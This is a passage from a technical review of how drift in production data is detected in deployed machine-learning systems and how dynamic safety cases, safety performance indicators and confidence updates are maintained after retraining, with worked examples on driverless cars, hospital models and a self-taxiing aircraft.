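| 1.5 in 10,000 | 277,000 | 42 | 14 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 78,000 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 7,400 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 in 10,000 | 2,100 | 2 | 2 |

These averages are approximations that ignore overshoot. The last failure usually takes the score past 20, so the true averages are somewhat higher, especially in the bottom rows. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the expected delay is longer when the harm is smaller.

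Waiting for 16 failures to detect a change may be acceptable if each is an unnecessary braking manoeuvre, but not if each kills a pedestrian. The number of failures hardly depends on how rare they are. Noticing a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10 million takes about 78 million uses, but still 16 failures. With a larger fleet, a developer would notice the increase sooner, but only after the same number of failures. For severe failures, the developer therefore needs a signal that comes before the failures themselves.

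In practice, a company would investigate the first death rather than wait for 16, just as Waymo investigated when one empty car drove into a flood. Investigating a single event can reveal its cause, but it can't show whether the overall rate has changed.

The example is also favourable because the rate doubles just as monitoring begins. Podkopaev and Ramdas's basic test tracks the average since the start. If a system runs for a year at the old rate and the rate then doubles, the average takes another year to reach 1.5 times the old rate. They suggest starting a new test at every step and raising the alarm when any test does. The newer tests leave out the old data, but the overall guarantee is weaker. With a 5% limit on each test's chance of a false alarm, false alarms are guaranteed only to be at least 20 steps apart on average. Guaranteeing a longer gap requires a stricter limit, which makes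 each test slower.

### Estimating failures without labels

Some newer methods try to detect harmful drift without knowing the correct answers. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues train a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each input. They track the share of inputs with a high predicted error and raise an alarm if that share grows.

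The method was tested on US census data, with models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Each model was trained on 2014 data from one state and then run on data from other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 inputs after they began, and fewer than 2% of its alarms were false. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been trivial. The false-alarm guarantee also depends on the assumption that inputs that look difficult but are actually easy do not become more common in production, which nobody can check without labels.

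*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method that uses disagreement instead. D3M creates many slightly different versions of a neural network's last layer, all consistent with the training data. On familiar inputs, these versions mostly give the same answers as the original. D3M raises an alarm if they disagree unusually often on new inputs. The table shows how often D3M and three older methods detected a harmful shift from only 50 inputs, with a false-alarm limit of 10%.

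| Method | Heart-disease records | Everyday photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier that tries to tell old inputs from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Comparison of the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Detectron, an older disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The results of 4% and 12% are about what false alarms alone would produce. The best method on the heart records was therefore useless on the photographs, and a developer can't know in advance which kind of drift will occur. Detectron did better than D3M on two of the three data sets, but it needs the original training data and has to be trained further during use, which may be impractical in a car or forbidden for patient records. D3M's results on the heart records also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

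D3M relies on disagreement between versions of the model, so it can reveal errors only where those versions are unsure, and it misses cases where they all confidently make the same mistake.

### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026) shows how weakly changes in data can be linked to harm. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or reducing the contrast, and gave them to two public models. A monitor of the models' internal representation of the images raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and a monitor of the models' outputs did so in 52%.

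They then made six changes directly to the internal representation that left every output the same, so none could have affected a patient. The internal monitor flagged all six, while the output monitor flagged none.

Changes in the models' output, measured by the average predicted probability, were the best guide to whether their probability estimates had got worse. But a signal from the internal representation was the best guide to two other measures of performance, including how well the models ranked patients. Both models performed below the study's quality threshold before any alteration, so the figures may not apply to a model that a hospital would use.

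Harmless drift also occurs outside the laboratory. When Covid-19 reached the hospitals that Kore and colleagues studied, their method detected the change in the X-rays after a delay, but the model's overall ability to rank patients stayed about the same. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, and its performance declined little in the following years. D3M rarely raised an alarm on the later records, while some older detectors raised more.

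In other cases an alarm does coincide with harm. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks X-rays for the position of a feeding tube. When images came from another manufacturer's equipment, a drift test gave a clear alarm and the model's performance fell.

Kore and colleagues argue that a drift alarm is useful even when the drift is harmless, because a hospital can use it to decide when to pay for new labels and test the model again. In a safety case, such an alarm can show that the evidence no longer supports a claim, even if the claim is still true. But investigating alarms takes time, and staff who find that many are harmless may start to ignore them.

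Harmful drift is harder to detect when the inputs stay the same. SafeML, D3M and a detector of unfamiliar inputs would all have missed the Welsh speed-limit change, because it did not alter the street images. Only new labels, or somebody who knew about the law, could have revealed it. A fall in performance is not enough to identify concept drift, because changes in the inputs or in how common a disease is can cause the same fall. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, the report of an expert group convened by the UK's medicines regulator.

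### Late labels and small groups

If a model predicts death within 14 days, a complete set of labels takes at least 14 days to collect. If a ward admits 10 patients a day and a test needs 150 results after a change, admitting those patients takes 15 days and the last results take another 14. The alarm therefore comes after about 29 days, when the ward has admitted 290 patients under the new conditions. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method accepts late labels, but it cannot shorten the delay.

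Some failures are never labelled. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, there is no collision and perhaps no record of the miss. Monitoring based on reported failures would count this as a success.

Averages can also hide a failure that affects a small group. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of patients from two hospital sites, overall performance measures moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual diseases were more sensitive to the change. If the failure rate in the doubling example doubled only for a group that accounts for 2% of uses, the overall rate would rise from 1 to 1.02 in 10,000, which is practically impossible to notice.

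Testing each group separately solves this, but the test needs 78,000 uses by members of the group, which takes 3.9 million uses in total. If the developer monitors 20 groups and wants a 5% limit on false alarms across all of them, each test gets a limit of 0.25%. Its score must then reach 400 instead of 20, which doubles the delay to about 7.8 million uses. The developer also has to know which groups to monitor, and a group such as construction workers may not appear in any record.

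### When the monitor itself drifts

A reference sample from 2024 becomes less relevant as streets and cars change, and a detector that uses it will raise more and more alarms about harmless differences. Replacing the sample every month with recent data prevents this, but can hide slow drift. If images get 1% darker each month, each month looks much like the one before, but after two years the images are more than 20% darker.

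Programs that label data automatically can become less accurate as the data changes. Many hospitals use software to extract labels from doctors' notes. Kore and colleagues cite research showing that doctors write more negatively about obese patients. If a hospital starts to treat more obese patients, the software may mislabel more cases, and a model checked against those labels may seem to get better or worse when its performance hasn't changed.

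Labels from other data sets are a poor substitute for labels from production data. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested ways to detect when two models agree on a wrong answer. In one comparison, a detector trained with labels from related data sets scored a wrong agreement higher than a correct one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple measure of confidence that used no labels did so 77% of the time. Labels were useful only if they came from the same data that the models were used on.

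### The price of earlier warnings

Developers can track a more frequent event, such as hard braking, that tends to rise along with severe failures. Safety performance indicators often measure such events. If hard braking is 100 times as common as collisions and both rates double, Wald's test needs fewer than 800 uses to detect the change, instead of 78,000. This depends on the link between the two events, which drift can break. If drivers behind the car learn to keep their distance, hard braking may cause fewer collisions.

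Rotalinti and colleagues describe a software update to a mammography scanner that tripled the share of women whom an AI system recalled for further tests, although nobody had changed the AI. A clinic that counted recalls could have noticed the increase without knowing who had cancer. But recalls can also rise for good reason. When screening resumed after the pandemic, clinics found many more cancers because of the backlog.

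Disagreement between two sensors can reveal drift. In the earlier example, each sensor misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 in clear weather and 1 in 10 in fog. When the share of fog rises from 1% to 10%, the rate at which exactly one sensor detects an obstacle rises from about 38 to 198 in 10,000. Wald's test would detect this change after about 180 obstacles, again ignoring overshoot. By then, both sensors will have missed an average of only about 0.2 obstacles, so the alarm will usually come before the first dangerous failure.

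Tracking disagreements between two sensors is much better than waiting for failures, but it requires a second sensor and a way to match their detections. The disagreement rate also understates the danger, because it increases only fivefold while joint misses increase tenfold. If neither sensor can detect a new type of obstacle, both will miss it and no disagreement will be recorded.

People can also label a random sample of production data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of labels needed by combining them with a second model's guesses. Suppose the second model's guesses put the deployed model's error rate at 4% on a large unlabelled sample. On a small labelled sample, the guesses put it at 5%, but the true rate is 7%. The guesses therefore underestimate the error rate by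 2 points, and the corrected estimate for production data is 6%. The correction works however bad the guesses are, but good guesses make the estimate more precise.

In the main experiment, images gradually got noisier, and at each step the monitor received one human label and 15 unlabelled images. The average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760 and human labels alone at about step 800, while a method without human labels raised none during the experiment. Adding the second model therefore reduced the number of human labels needed after step 600 from about 200 to about 160. The false-alarm limit was 25%, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarm further.

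The combined method brought a similar gain for a language model that answers questions. The questions became harder from step 200, and the average error passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. The alarm came earlier with a better second model. In a comparison of several, the average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

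Human labelling works well for detecting common errors but takes much longer for rare ones. To detect an error rate doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000, people would have to label about 78,000 inputs, which takes 1,300 hours at one minute each. They would also have to make far fewer than 1 mistake in 10,000, or their own errors would outnumber the model's. A developer can save time by labelling mainly the inputs on which two sensors disagree or a detector raises an alarm. But that sample contains none of the failures that every monitor missed, so the developer still needs to label some inputs that no monitor flagged.

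## How can operating data confirm or overturn a claim in the safety case?

A safety team can't tell from a drift alarm which claims to doubt, or how much, unless someone has linked the measurements to the claims, preferably before the system enters service. Traditional safety cases rarely had these links. Diemert (*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, 2026) writes that developers largely treated safety cases as one-off documents for getting a system approved, and did not necessarily maintain them afterwards. According to Denney, Menzies and Pai (*Dynamic Assurance Cases*, 2023), the traditional view was that an argument that needed updating in service must have been invalid to begin with.

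*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes an alternative, the dynamic safety case, in which operating data can change the argument itself. Habli's *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance* describes a cycle of four activities: identify, monitor, analyse and respond. For SMIRK, the team might identify the share of construction workers among pedestrians as a source of doubt and monitor it on the road. If the share grew, the team would recalculate the overall miss rate and respond by lowering the car's speed near roadworks or withdrawing the claim.

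Practical examples are still scarce a decade later, so *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* tries the idea on robots that work alongside people. Diemert describes applying it to a rail control system, where developers use operating data to check claims about the transparency of a learned model. An independent authority assesses each new version of that safety case.

### Safety performance indicators

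The usual link between a measurement and a claim is a safety performance indicator, which pairs the measurement with a threshold. If the measured value breaches the threshold, the claim is false. These indicators are central to UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products.

Many useful measurements are not safety performance indicators, because they have no threshold or no claim attached. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives the example of how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters for comfort but may be unrelated to crashes. Even the share of objects a camera misses is not an indicator until someone works out how good the camera has to be, given the car's other sensors.

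Some thresholds make sense only for a whole fleet. If a safety case claims at most one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident does not refute the claim. A fleet with exactly this rate has a 63% chance of at least one incident in its first 100 million kilometres. Three or more incidents over that distance would be better evidence against the claim, since the chance of that at the allowed rate is only 8%.

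Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators count events that tend to precede harm, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, report that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. The standard also recommends comparing predictions based on leading indicators with the lagging results recorded later, which can reveal that, because of drift, the leading indicators no longer predict harm reliably.

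Ratiu and colleagues also point out that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold, for example when the system fails to detect pedestrians but they step back soon enough to avoid a collision. A breach is therefore stronger evidence against a claim than the absence of a breach is for it.

### Asking what would refute each claim

Engineers often choose indicators by judgement, or use whatever data the system already records. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) derive them from the safety case instead. They go through the argument element by element and ask what could happen in service that would defeat each one. For each answer, they specify what to monitor and what result should trigger a review. The table shows some of the results for their example, the object detector of a driverless car.

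| What would undermine the argument | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The detector performs worse than in testing | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles exceed the test rate by 10% |
| Conditions differ from those expected | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images fall outside the test distribution |
| The car differs from the test vehicle | Changes to sensors and processors | Notice of a modification |
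| The camera drifts | Rate of drift in its images | Drift is faster than the design assumed |
| The software differs from the version in the argument | Version number | An unapproved version is running |

Several of these monitors are records that somebody has to read, so the method can cover changes that no statistical test on the inputs could find, such as the new Welsh speed limit. If the developers of a speed-limit model had asked what would refute the claim "the labels are correct", one answer would have been a change in the law.

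The 10% trigger is deliberately stricter than the safety requirement. In the example, the detector did much better in testing than it had to, so it still meets the requirement after a 10% rise in misses, and the team has time to investigate. But 1,000 miles are unlikely to provide enough data for the trigger. If the fleet normally misses 10 pedestrians per 1,000 miles, it will miss 12 or more in about 30% of 1,000-mile stretches by chance alone. For a 10% rise to equal two standard deviations, the team has to count about 400 misses, which takes about 40,000 miles.

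Once a trigger fires, the team assesses which branches of the argument depend on it, whether the problem affects the whole fleet or only one region, and whether the trigger was badly chosen. The team then has to either act, for example by limiting the car's speed, or write a rebuttal. A rebuttal might argue that the car's other sensors make up for the missed detections, or that the trigger fired in unusual weather that is unlikely to return. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want these rebuttals added to the argument, where others can check them. That seems wise, since a team that explains away every breach could keep claiming its safety case is valid while the risk grows.

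In *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) combine this kind of questioning with a numerical record of how uncertain each claim is. They use the combination to derive indicators for a system that helps cars through construction zones.

### Finding out which outputs were wrong

The first trigger in the table requires a count of missed pedestrians, but a car usually doesn't detect its own misses. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts can determine afterwards what the correct output was, using the example of a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes.

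When the monitor allows a movement, analysts can often check the decision by looking at what happened next. When it intervenes, they have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, including how other road users would have reacted. This is because braking changes the outcome, and a car that brakes and hits nothing may not have needed to brake. In one invented log entry, the monitor intervened when an object was 22.4 metres away and getting closer at 7.3 metres per second, and the reconstruction showed a false alarm. Such a finding depends on the model used for the reconstruction, and Salako and Muhammad leave errors of this kind out of their calculations.

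Analysts also need to know what kind of failure occurred. Many logs record that the software failed, but not whether it intervened needlessly or failed to intervene when it should have. Salako and Muhammad find that reliability claims based on such data can be dangerously optimistic, even when an assessor tries to use the data cautiously.

### Indicators that check the indicators

A set of indicators can be inadequate or become so. Ratiu and colleagues propose eight "meta-indicators" to detect this. One tracks losses that occurred without any earlier breach lower down in the argument, which means the leading indicators gave no warning. Another tracks breaches that occur before the team has finished analysing the previous ones, a sign that the team can't keep up. A third tracks breaches whose cause nobody can find.

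Waymo's freeway recalls illustrate two other checks, of whether a new response or a restriction stops further breaches. Its cars entered closed lanes again after the June software update, and again within days of the November update. Under Ratiu and colleagues' scheme, after repeated breaches following a restriction, the operator should tighten restrictions at once and possibly ground the fleet.

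Ratiu and colleagues describe their set of indicators as incomplete. The meta-indicator for missing warnings also works only after a loss, so it can improve the next set but can't prevent that loss.

### A worked example: the taxiing aircraft

A trigger's output is yes or no, and Herd and colleagues note in their work on CUBICS that most monitors of this kind do not quantify confidence. Some researchers therefore give each claim a confidence score. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), for instance, operating data can raise or lower the score of every goal in the diagram, and a low score can reopen a claim.

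Denney and Pai show how to calculate such numbers for their self-taxiing aircraft. The scenario is a wet runway at dusk with poor visibility. One safeguard disengages the neural network when the network's position estimates become unreliable. Before approval, this safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests. They treat the probability that it works as fixed but unknown, and represent what they know about it with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. The mean of this distribution is 24/32, or 0.75.

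Suppose that operators then relax the safeguard, and it fails in 4 of the next 10 taxi operations. Denney and Pai count failures against the original requirement, because otherwise relaxing the safeguard would make failures disappear from the record. Under their assumptions, Bayes' theorem amounts to adding up the old and new counts:

updated estimate = (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 0.714

The estimated probability that the runway markings are obscured also rises, from 5% to 6.7%, because the safeguard could only have failed if it was needed. With both changes, the estimated probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises by a factor of 1.49, from 1.60 to 2.39 per 100,000 operations. The risk stays in the "low" category, so a team that checked only the category would miss the increase.

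The operators next let the aircraft stray further from the centreline and delay its emergency braking, which now works about 96% of the time. The estimate rises to about 24 overruns per 100,000 operations, which is 15 times the approved baseline and above the safety target. The operators may still have seen no accident, since even at this rate there is a 79% chance of no overrun in 1,000 operations. They can therefore detect the danger much earlier from the safeguards' records than from accident records.

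The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the six operations without a failure inconsistently. It counts them as successes for the safeguard, but also as operations in which the markings were visible and the safeguard was presumably not needed. If the safeguard was needed only four times and failed each time, its estimate falls to 24/36, or 0.667, and the ratio rises from 1.49 to about 1.7. If the markings were obscured in all ten operations, the ratio is about 2.1. A team that adopts this method therefore has to record how often each safeguard was needed, as well as how often it failed.

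Denney and Pai also derive an indicator that allows the safeguard at most 2 failures in 10 operations. The four failures breach it. However, a safeguard that still works 75% of the time, as it did in testing, would breach it in 47% of sets of ten operations. One whose success rate had dropped to 60% would still meet it in 17% of sets.

### When the success rate is not fixed

The update from 0.75 to 0.714 assumes that the safeguard had the same success rate in the flight tests and in service. Drift breaks this assumption. In the example, the operators have changed the safeguard, so the 32 flight tests measured an earlier version of it. The ten new operations alone give an estimate of 0.6.

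The updated estimate is an average of 0.75 and 0.6, weighted by the 32 old tests and 10 new operations. If the safeguard had worked in 2,400 of 3,200 old tests, the same four failures would have lowered the estimate only from 0.75 to 0.7495. A developer who tests more before release will therefore be slower to notice a change in the success rate. If the true rate has dropped to 0.6 and stays there, the estimate takes 64 new operations to fall to 0.65 after 32 old tests, but 6,400 after 3,200 old tests.

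The beta distribution also narrows, with its standard deviation falling from 0.075 to 0.069. This happens even though the new results disagree with the old ones, because the calculation counts all 42 results as evidence about the same number.

Relying only on the new operations would be equally wrong. There are only ten results, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0.26 to 0.88. An unchanged safeguard with a success rate of 0.75 would have a 22% chance of failing at least four times in ten operations. So although the team knows that the operators relaxed the safeguard, the data do not show whether its success rate has changed.

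Denney and Pai accept that their statistical model may be suitable only at first, and that engineers need to recheck its assumptions as data accumulate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires fewer prior beliefs but doesn't remove this problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* also uses it with a model that assumes a constant event rate.

### Discounting old evidence

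One compromise is to keep the old evidence but give it less weight. *Dynamic trees for streaming and massive data contexts* (2012) includes a formula for this, in which the probability of the old data is raised to a power *λ* between 0 and 1. With *λ* = 1, the result is the ordinary Bayesian update, and with *λ* = 0 the old data have no effect. For the taxiing aircraft, the estimate becomes

(24*λ* + 6) / (32*λ* + 10)

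The table applies this to the original 32 flight tests and to the larger stock of 3,200.

| Weight of old tests (*λ*) | Estimate with 32 old tests | Estimate with 3,200 old tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.714 | 0.750 |
| 0.5 | 0.692 | 0.749 |
| 0.1 | 0.636 | 0.745 |
| 0.01 | 0.605 | 0.714 |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The right weight depends on how much the safeguard or its environment has changed, which the formula can't determine. Even a weight of 0.1 makes little difference when there are many old tests.

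If drift is continuous, a program can apply the discount again at every update, so that each result counts for less as it gets older. In a simulation in *Online Bayesian changepoint detection for network Poisson processes with community structure* (2024), the rate of an event suddenly changed, and the estimate reached the new rate much faster with this kind of discounting than without it.

But forgetting also makes an estimate sensitive to chance. To limit this, the method in *Bayesian Basin Tracking* (2026), a paper on systems that can settle into several different states, compares two predictions of the newest counts, one from the accumulated history and one from a fresh start with almost no prior knowledge. It resets the estimate only if the fresh start predicts those counts sufficiently better. In the aircraft example, this test would keep the flight-test results, because four failures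 in ten are about 2.3 times as probable under the history as under the fresh start.

Forgetting old evidence makes claims about rare failures especially hard to support. If each new use multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by *λ*, the total weight cannot exceed 1/(1 − *λ*) uses. A claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000 uses without a failure, so *λ* must be at least 0.99997. At that value, old evidence takes about 20,000 uses to lose half its weight. Faster forgetting would leave too little evidence to support the claim, even if the system never failed.

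The age of data is also a poor measure of its relevance. For a car entering its second winter, results from last January are more relevant than results from July. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues instead rely on the belief that the new conditions are no worse than the old. Their method so far covers only changes in the environment, so it could not be used when operators have relaxed a safeguard.

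### Cutting confidence at the first violation

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, by Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, replaces the ordinary Bayesian update to make confidence rise slowly while an indicator holds and fall immediately when it doesn't.

Subjective logic describes an opinion about a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After *r* passes and *s* violations,

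belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

A window with 9 passes and 1 violation therefore gives a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.083 and an uncertainty of 0.167. With 900 passes and 100 violations, belief would be 0.898 and uncertainty 0.002. The pass rate is 0.9 in both cases, so an ordinary probability would not show the difference in the amount of evidence.

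To update the opinion about the claim, the program first merges the existing opinion with the one from the latest window, which adds up their evidence and reduces uncertainty. If the window contains violations, the program then moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the window's disbelief.

A claim that starts with 98 passes and no violations has a belief of 0.98. If the second step moves exactly the share given by the window's disbelief, a window with 9 passes and 1 violation reduces this belief to 0.89. It then takes 49 windows without a violation to get back to 0.98.

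Herd, Heinemann and colleagues tried the rule on a detector for traffic cones in a driving simulator. In earlier tests, the detector had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gave a belief of 0.956. They added some uncertainty because the test data might have been flawed. In the simulated drives, they grouped frames into windows of ten and counted a frame as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. When the detector made several mistakes in one scene, probably because some cones hid others, belief in the claim dropped at once and recovered slowly. Belief rose steadily in a drive without violations. After a short drive at night, much uncertainty remained.

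These results show that the rule works as intended, but the conditions were easy. The simulator knew where every cone was, whereas a real car would need people or a second sensor to find the cones it missed. The method also assumes that windows are independent. If a car drives slowly past a row of half-hidden cones, one window is much like the next, so uncertainty shrinks faster than it should. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues plan to address this, and they leave discounting old evidence to future work.

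Their monitor also counts a frame with no cones in range as a pass, a weakness the paper does not discuss. An hour of driving on an empty road could therefore raise confidence in the cone detector, even though there were no cones to detect. As with the aircraft's safeguard, the count should include only cases that required the component to act.

### Comparing the two methods

The table applies both methods to the same data to show how they differ. It shows the aircraft's safeguard before and after the ten operations with four failures. In the last column, those operations count as one window, and the assumption about the second step is the same as above.

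| Old tests | Denney and Pai's estimate | Belief under the subjective-logic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 24 successes in 32 | 0.750 → 0.714 | 0.706 → 0.455 |
| 2,400 successes in 3,200 | 0.750 → 0.750 | 0.750 → 0.499 |

When there are many old tests, new operating data barely change the Bayesian estimate. The subjective-logic rule reacts strongly regardless of how much evidence supports the existing belief, because its penalty is a share of that belief.

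The drawback of the subjective-logic rule is that its belief value stops matching how often the component works. Suppose that, for the claim with 98 passes, every later window has 9 passes and 1 violation, a steady pass rate of 90%. Under the same assumption, belief falls to 0.49 after ten windows and approaches zero if this continues, even though the component hasn't changed. The Bayesian estimate would be about 0.94 after ten windows and would settle at 0.9. If the safety case tolerates one violation in ten frames, the subjective-logic rule will eventually overturn a true claim.

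The rule therefore works best as an alarm for violations that should almost never happen. Denney and Pai's method is more useful for deciding what to do next, because it uses the state of each safeguard to calculate the probability of an accident, which a team can compare with the approved target. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues also consider the two methods complementary. A team could use the fast rule to decide when to investigate, then recalculate the accident risk using only the old evidence that still applies.

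Someone still has to decide how low a number may go before the system must stop. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a minimum time or number of observations, so that the system does not switch back and forth. This conflicts somewhat with their aim of reacting at once, although a team could start investigating immediately and delay only bigger steps such as retraining.

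Diemert warns that people easily misread such numbers. A confidence of 0.96 in a claim expresses how strongly an expert believes it, and does not mean that the system fails 4 times in 100. It is also unclear whether a rise from 0.87 to 0.89 should change a decision. Diemert's method, Certus, lets assessors use phrases such as "very high belief" and tie them to the value of an indicator. This avoids false precision, but a team would still have to agree beforehand which phrase is too weak to keep an aircraft in service.

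## How much of a safety case must be redone when the data change or the model is retrained?

When operating data overturn a claim in the safety case, the developer has to repair the case. Retraining the model on recent data is often the obvious repair, but it produces a new model that the old test results don't cover. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) points out that even a small change in the training data can affect a model unpredictably, so under current practice every retrained model needs a full new assessment and a new safety case. Developers must therefore either repeat a great deal of work each time they retrain or keep a model that no longer suits its conditions.

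Several methods are meant to limit how much of a safety case must be redone. They can save much of the work on requirements, data collection and labelling, but the model itself usually has to be tested again.

### What retraining can break

Suppose SMIRK's developers retrain it to recognise construction workers better. The old version missed the pedestrian in 2,927 of the verification images where the pedestrian was within 50 metres, and about 250 of those images showed the child. If the new version misses the worker in 1,500 fewer images but the child in 750 more, the overall miss rate falls from 3.2% to 2.4%, while the rate for the child quadruples.

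The numbers for the new version are invented, but such losses are common. A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines five updates of small open language models released between 2023 and 2025. Each new version was better on average, by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of 500 programming tasks, the old versions solved between 121 and 296, and the new versions failed between 17 and 40 of those. In another test, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, named the howler monkey.

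No single signal predicted which answers would flip. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This brought a clear gain in only one of three examples, where it added 1.8 percentage points, or about three tasks out of 164.

Comparing average scores does not reveal negative flips. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates this with two updates that have the same effect on overall accuracy, although one turns 1 prediction in 10 from right to wrong and the other 3 in 10. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), classifiers are most prone to negative flips when developers add new classes. Drift often makes new classes necessary, for example when electric scooters appear on the roads.

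A mathematical guarantee could reduce how much of a safety case must be redone after retraining. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a region of parameter values around the current model within which performance on the old data provably stays above a limit. If retraining moves the parameters outside this region, a program moves them back to a nearby point inside it. The developer can then keep the claim about the old data without repeating the tests behind it.

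The guarantee does not cover the new data, which are the reason for retraining. It also gets weaker as networks get larger, because the calculation becomes more pessimistic, and it allows for the limited size of the test sample in a demanding way. To certify a failure rate of at most *δ* with a probability *β* of being wrong, the developer needs at least

*N* = ln(1/*β*) / (2*δ*²)

test examples, even if the model never fails on any of them. For 1 failure in 10,000 at 95% confidence, that is about 150 million. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on standard image collections and on text tasks such as recognising hate speech, where much higher error rates are acceptable.

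### Tracing a change through the argument

Safety engineers had to update safety cases long before machine learning. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 1999) presents a procedure for doing this, based partly on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. One problem was that long text documents often made it hard to see which parts of an argument depended on others.

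The procedure begins with a damage phase, in which an engineer crosses out the element of the GSN diagram that the change calls into question and follows the arrows from there. A damaged piece of evidence casts doubt on every claim above it that relies on it. A damaged context box casts doubt on the claim it belongs to and everything below that claim, because the lower elements inherit the context.

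These rules are deliberately pessimistic. They mark every element that the change might affect, and the engineer then decides which ones it does affect. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for each decision that a marked element is unaffected, because a mistake in that decision can hide the full consequences of the change.

In the recovery phase, the engineer considers whether to weaken the requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence. The engineer then repairs the argument from the highest damaged claim down to the evidence. If the repair damages other parts of the argument, the procedure starts again.

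Kelly and McDermid describe a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of its code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the longest time measured in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The tests still support the claim by a wide margin, so the operator could accept a weaker argument, or postpone repairing the argument and combine this repair with others. The most effective repair is probably to rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, the engineers update that figure and the results behind it, and the 5-second claim still holds.

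The effects of a change in production data are harder to confine to one part of the safety case. The operational design domain is usually context for a claim near the top of the argument, so a change to it puts nearly everything below that claim in doubt. The reactor argument also had two different kinds of evidence, an analysis and a test, whereas two test results for a learned model may both come from the same outdated images.

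In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima reviewed 26 methods, published between 2000 and 2020, for keeping safety cases up to date. They found that companies still did this work by hand, which was expensive and led to errors. They judged that 17 of the methods can wrongly flag elements as affected by a change, and that only two can calculate how large the effect is. They also looked for methods that specifically handle a change in the operating environment, but their table of results lists none.

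In *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (2022), Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues present a tool that traces a change in a model's inputs to the data sets and performance requirements it affects, and recommends what to do. They demonstrated the tool on a pedestrian detector.

### Transfer assurance: repeating only the affected stages

Picardi and colleagues named their method after transfer learning, in which developers keep large parts of a neural network fixed and retrain the rest. Transfer assurance treats the safety case in a similar way:

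1. The developers build the safety case with AMLAS. They then derive monitors from it, much as Hawkins and Ryan Conmy do, and record why each monitor exists.
2. A monitor raises an alarm, or a developer proposes a change. People who understand the safety case assess which parts are affected and write a report. Picardi and colleagues do not expect a program to do this.
3. The team chooses a response. Sometimes it can restrict how the system is used and update the scope of the safety case, without changing the model.
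4. If the model needs retraining, the team plans the retraining so that as little as possible of the safety work has to be repeated. It then repeats only the affected AMLAS activities.
5. The team updates the monitors to match the new evidence and assumptions, and the system returns to normal operation.

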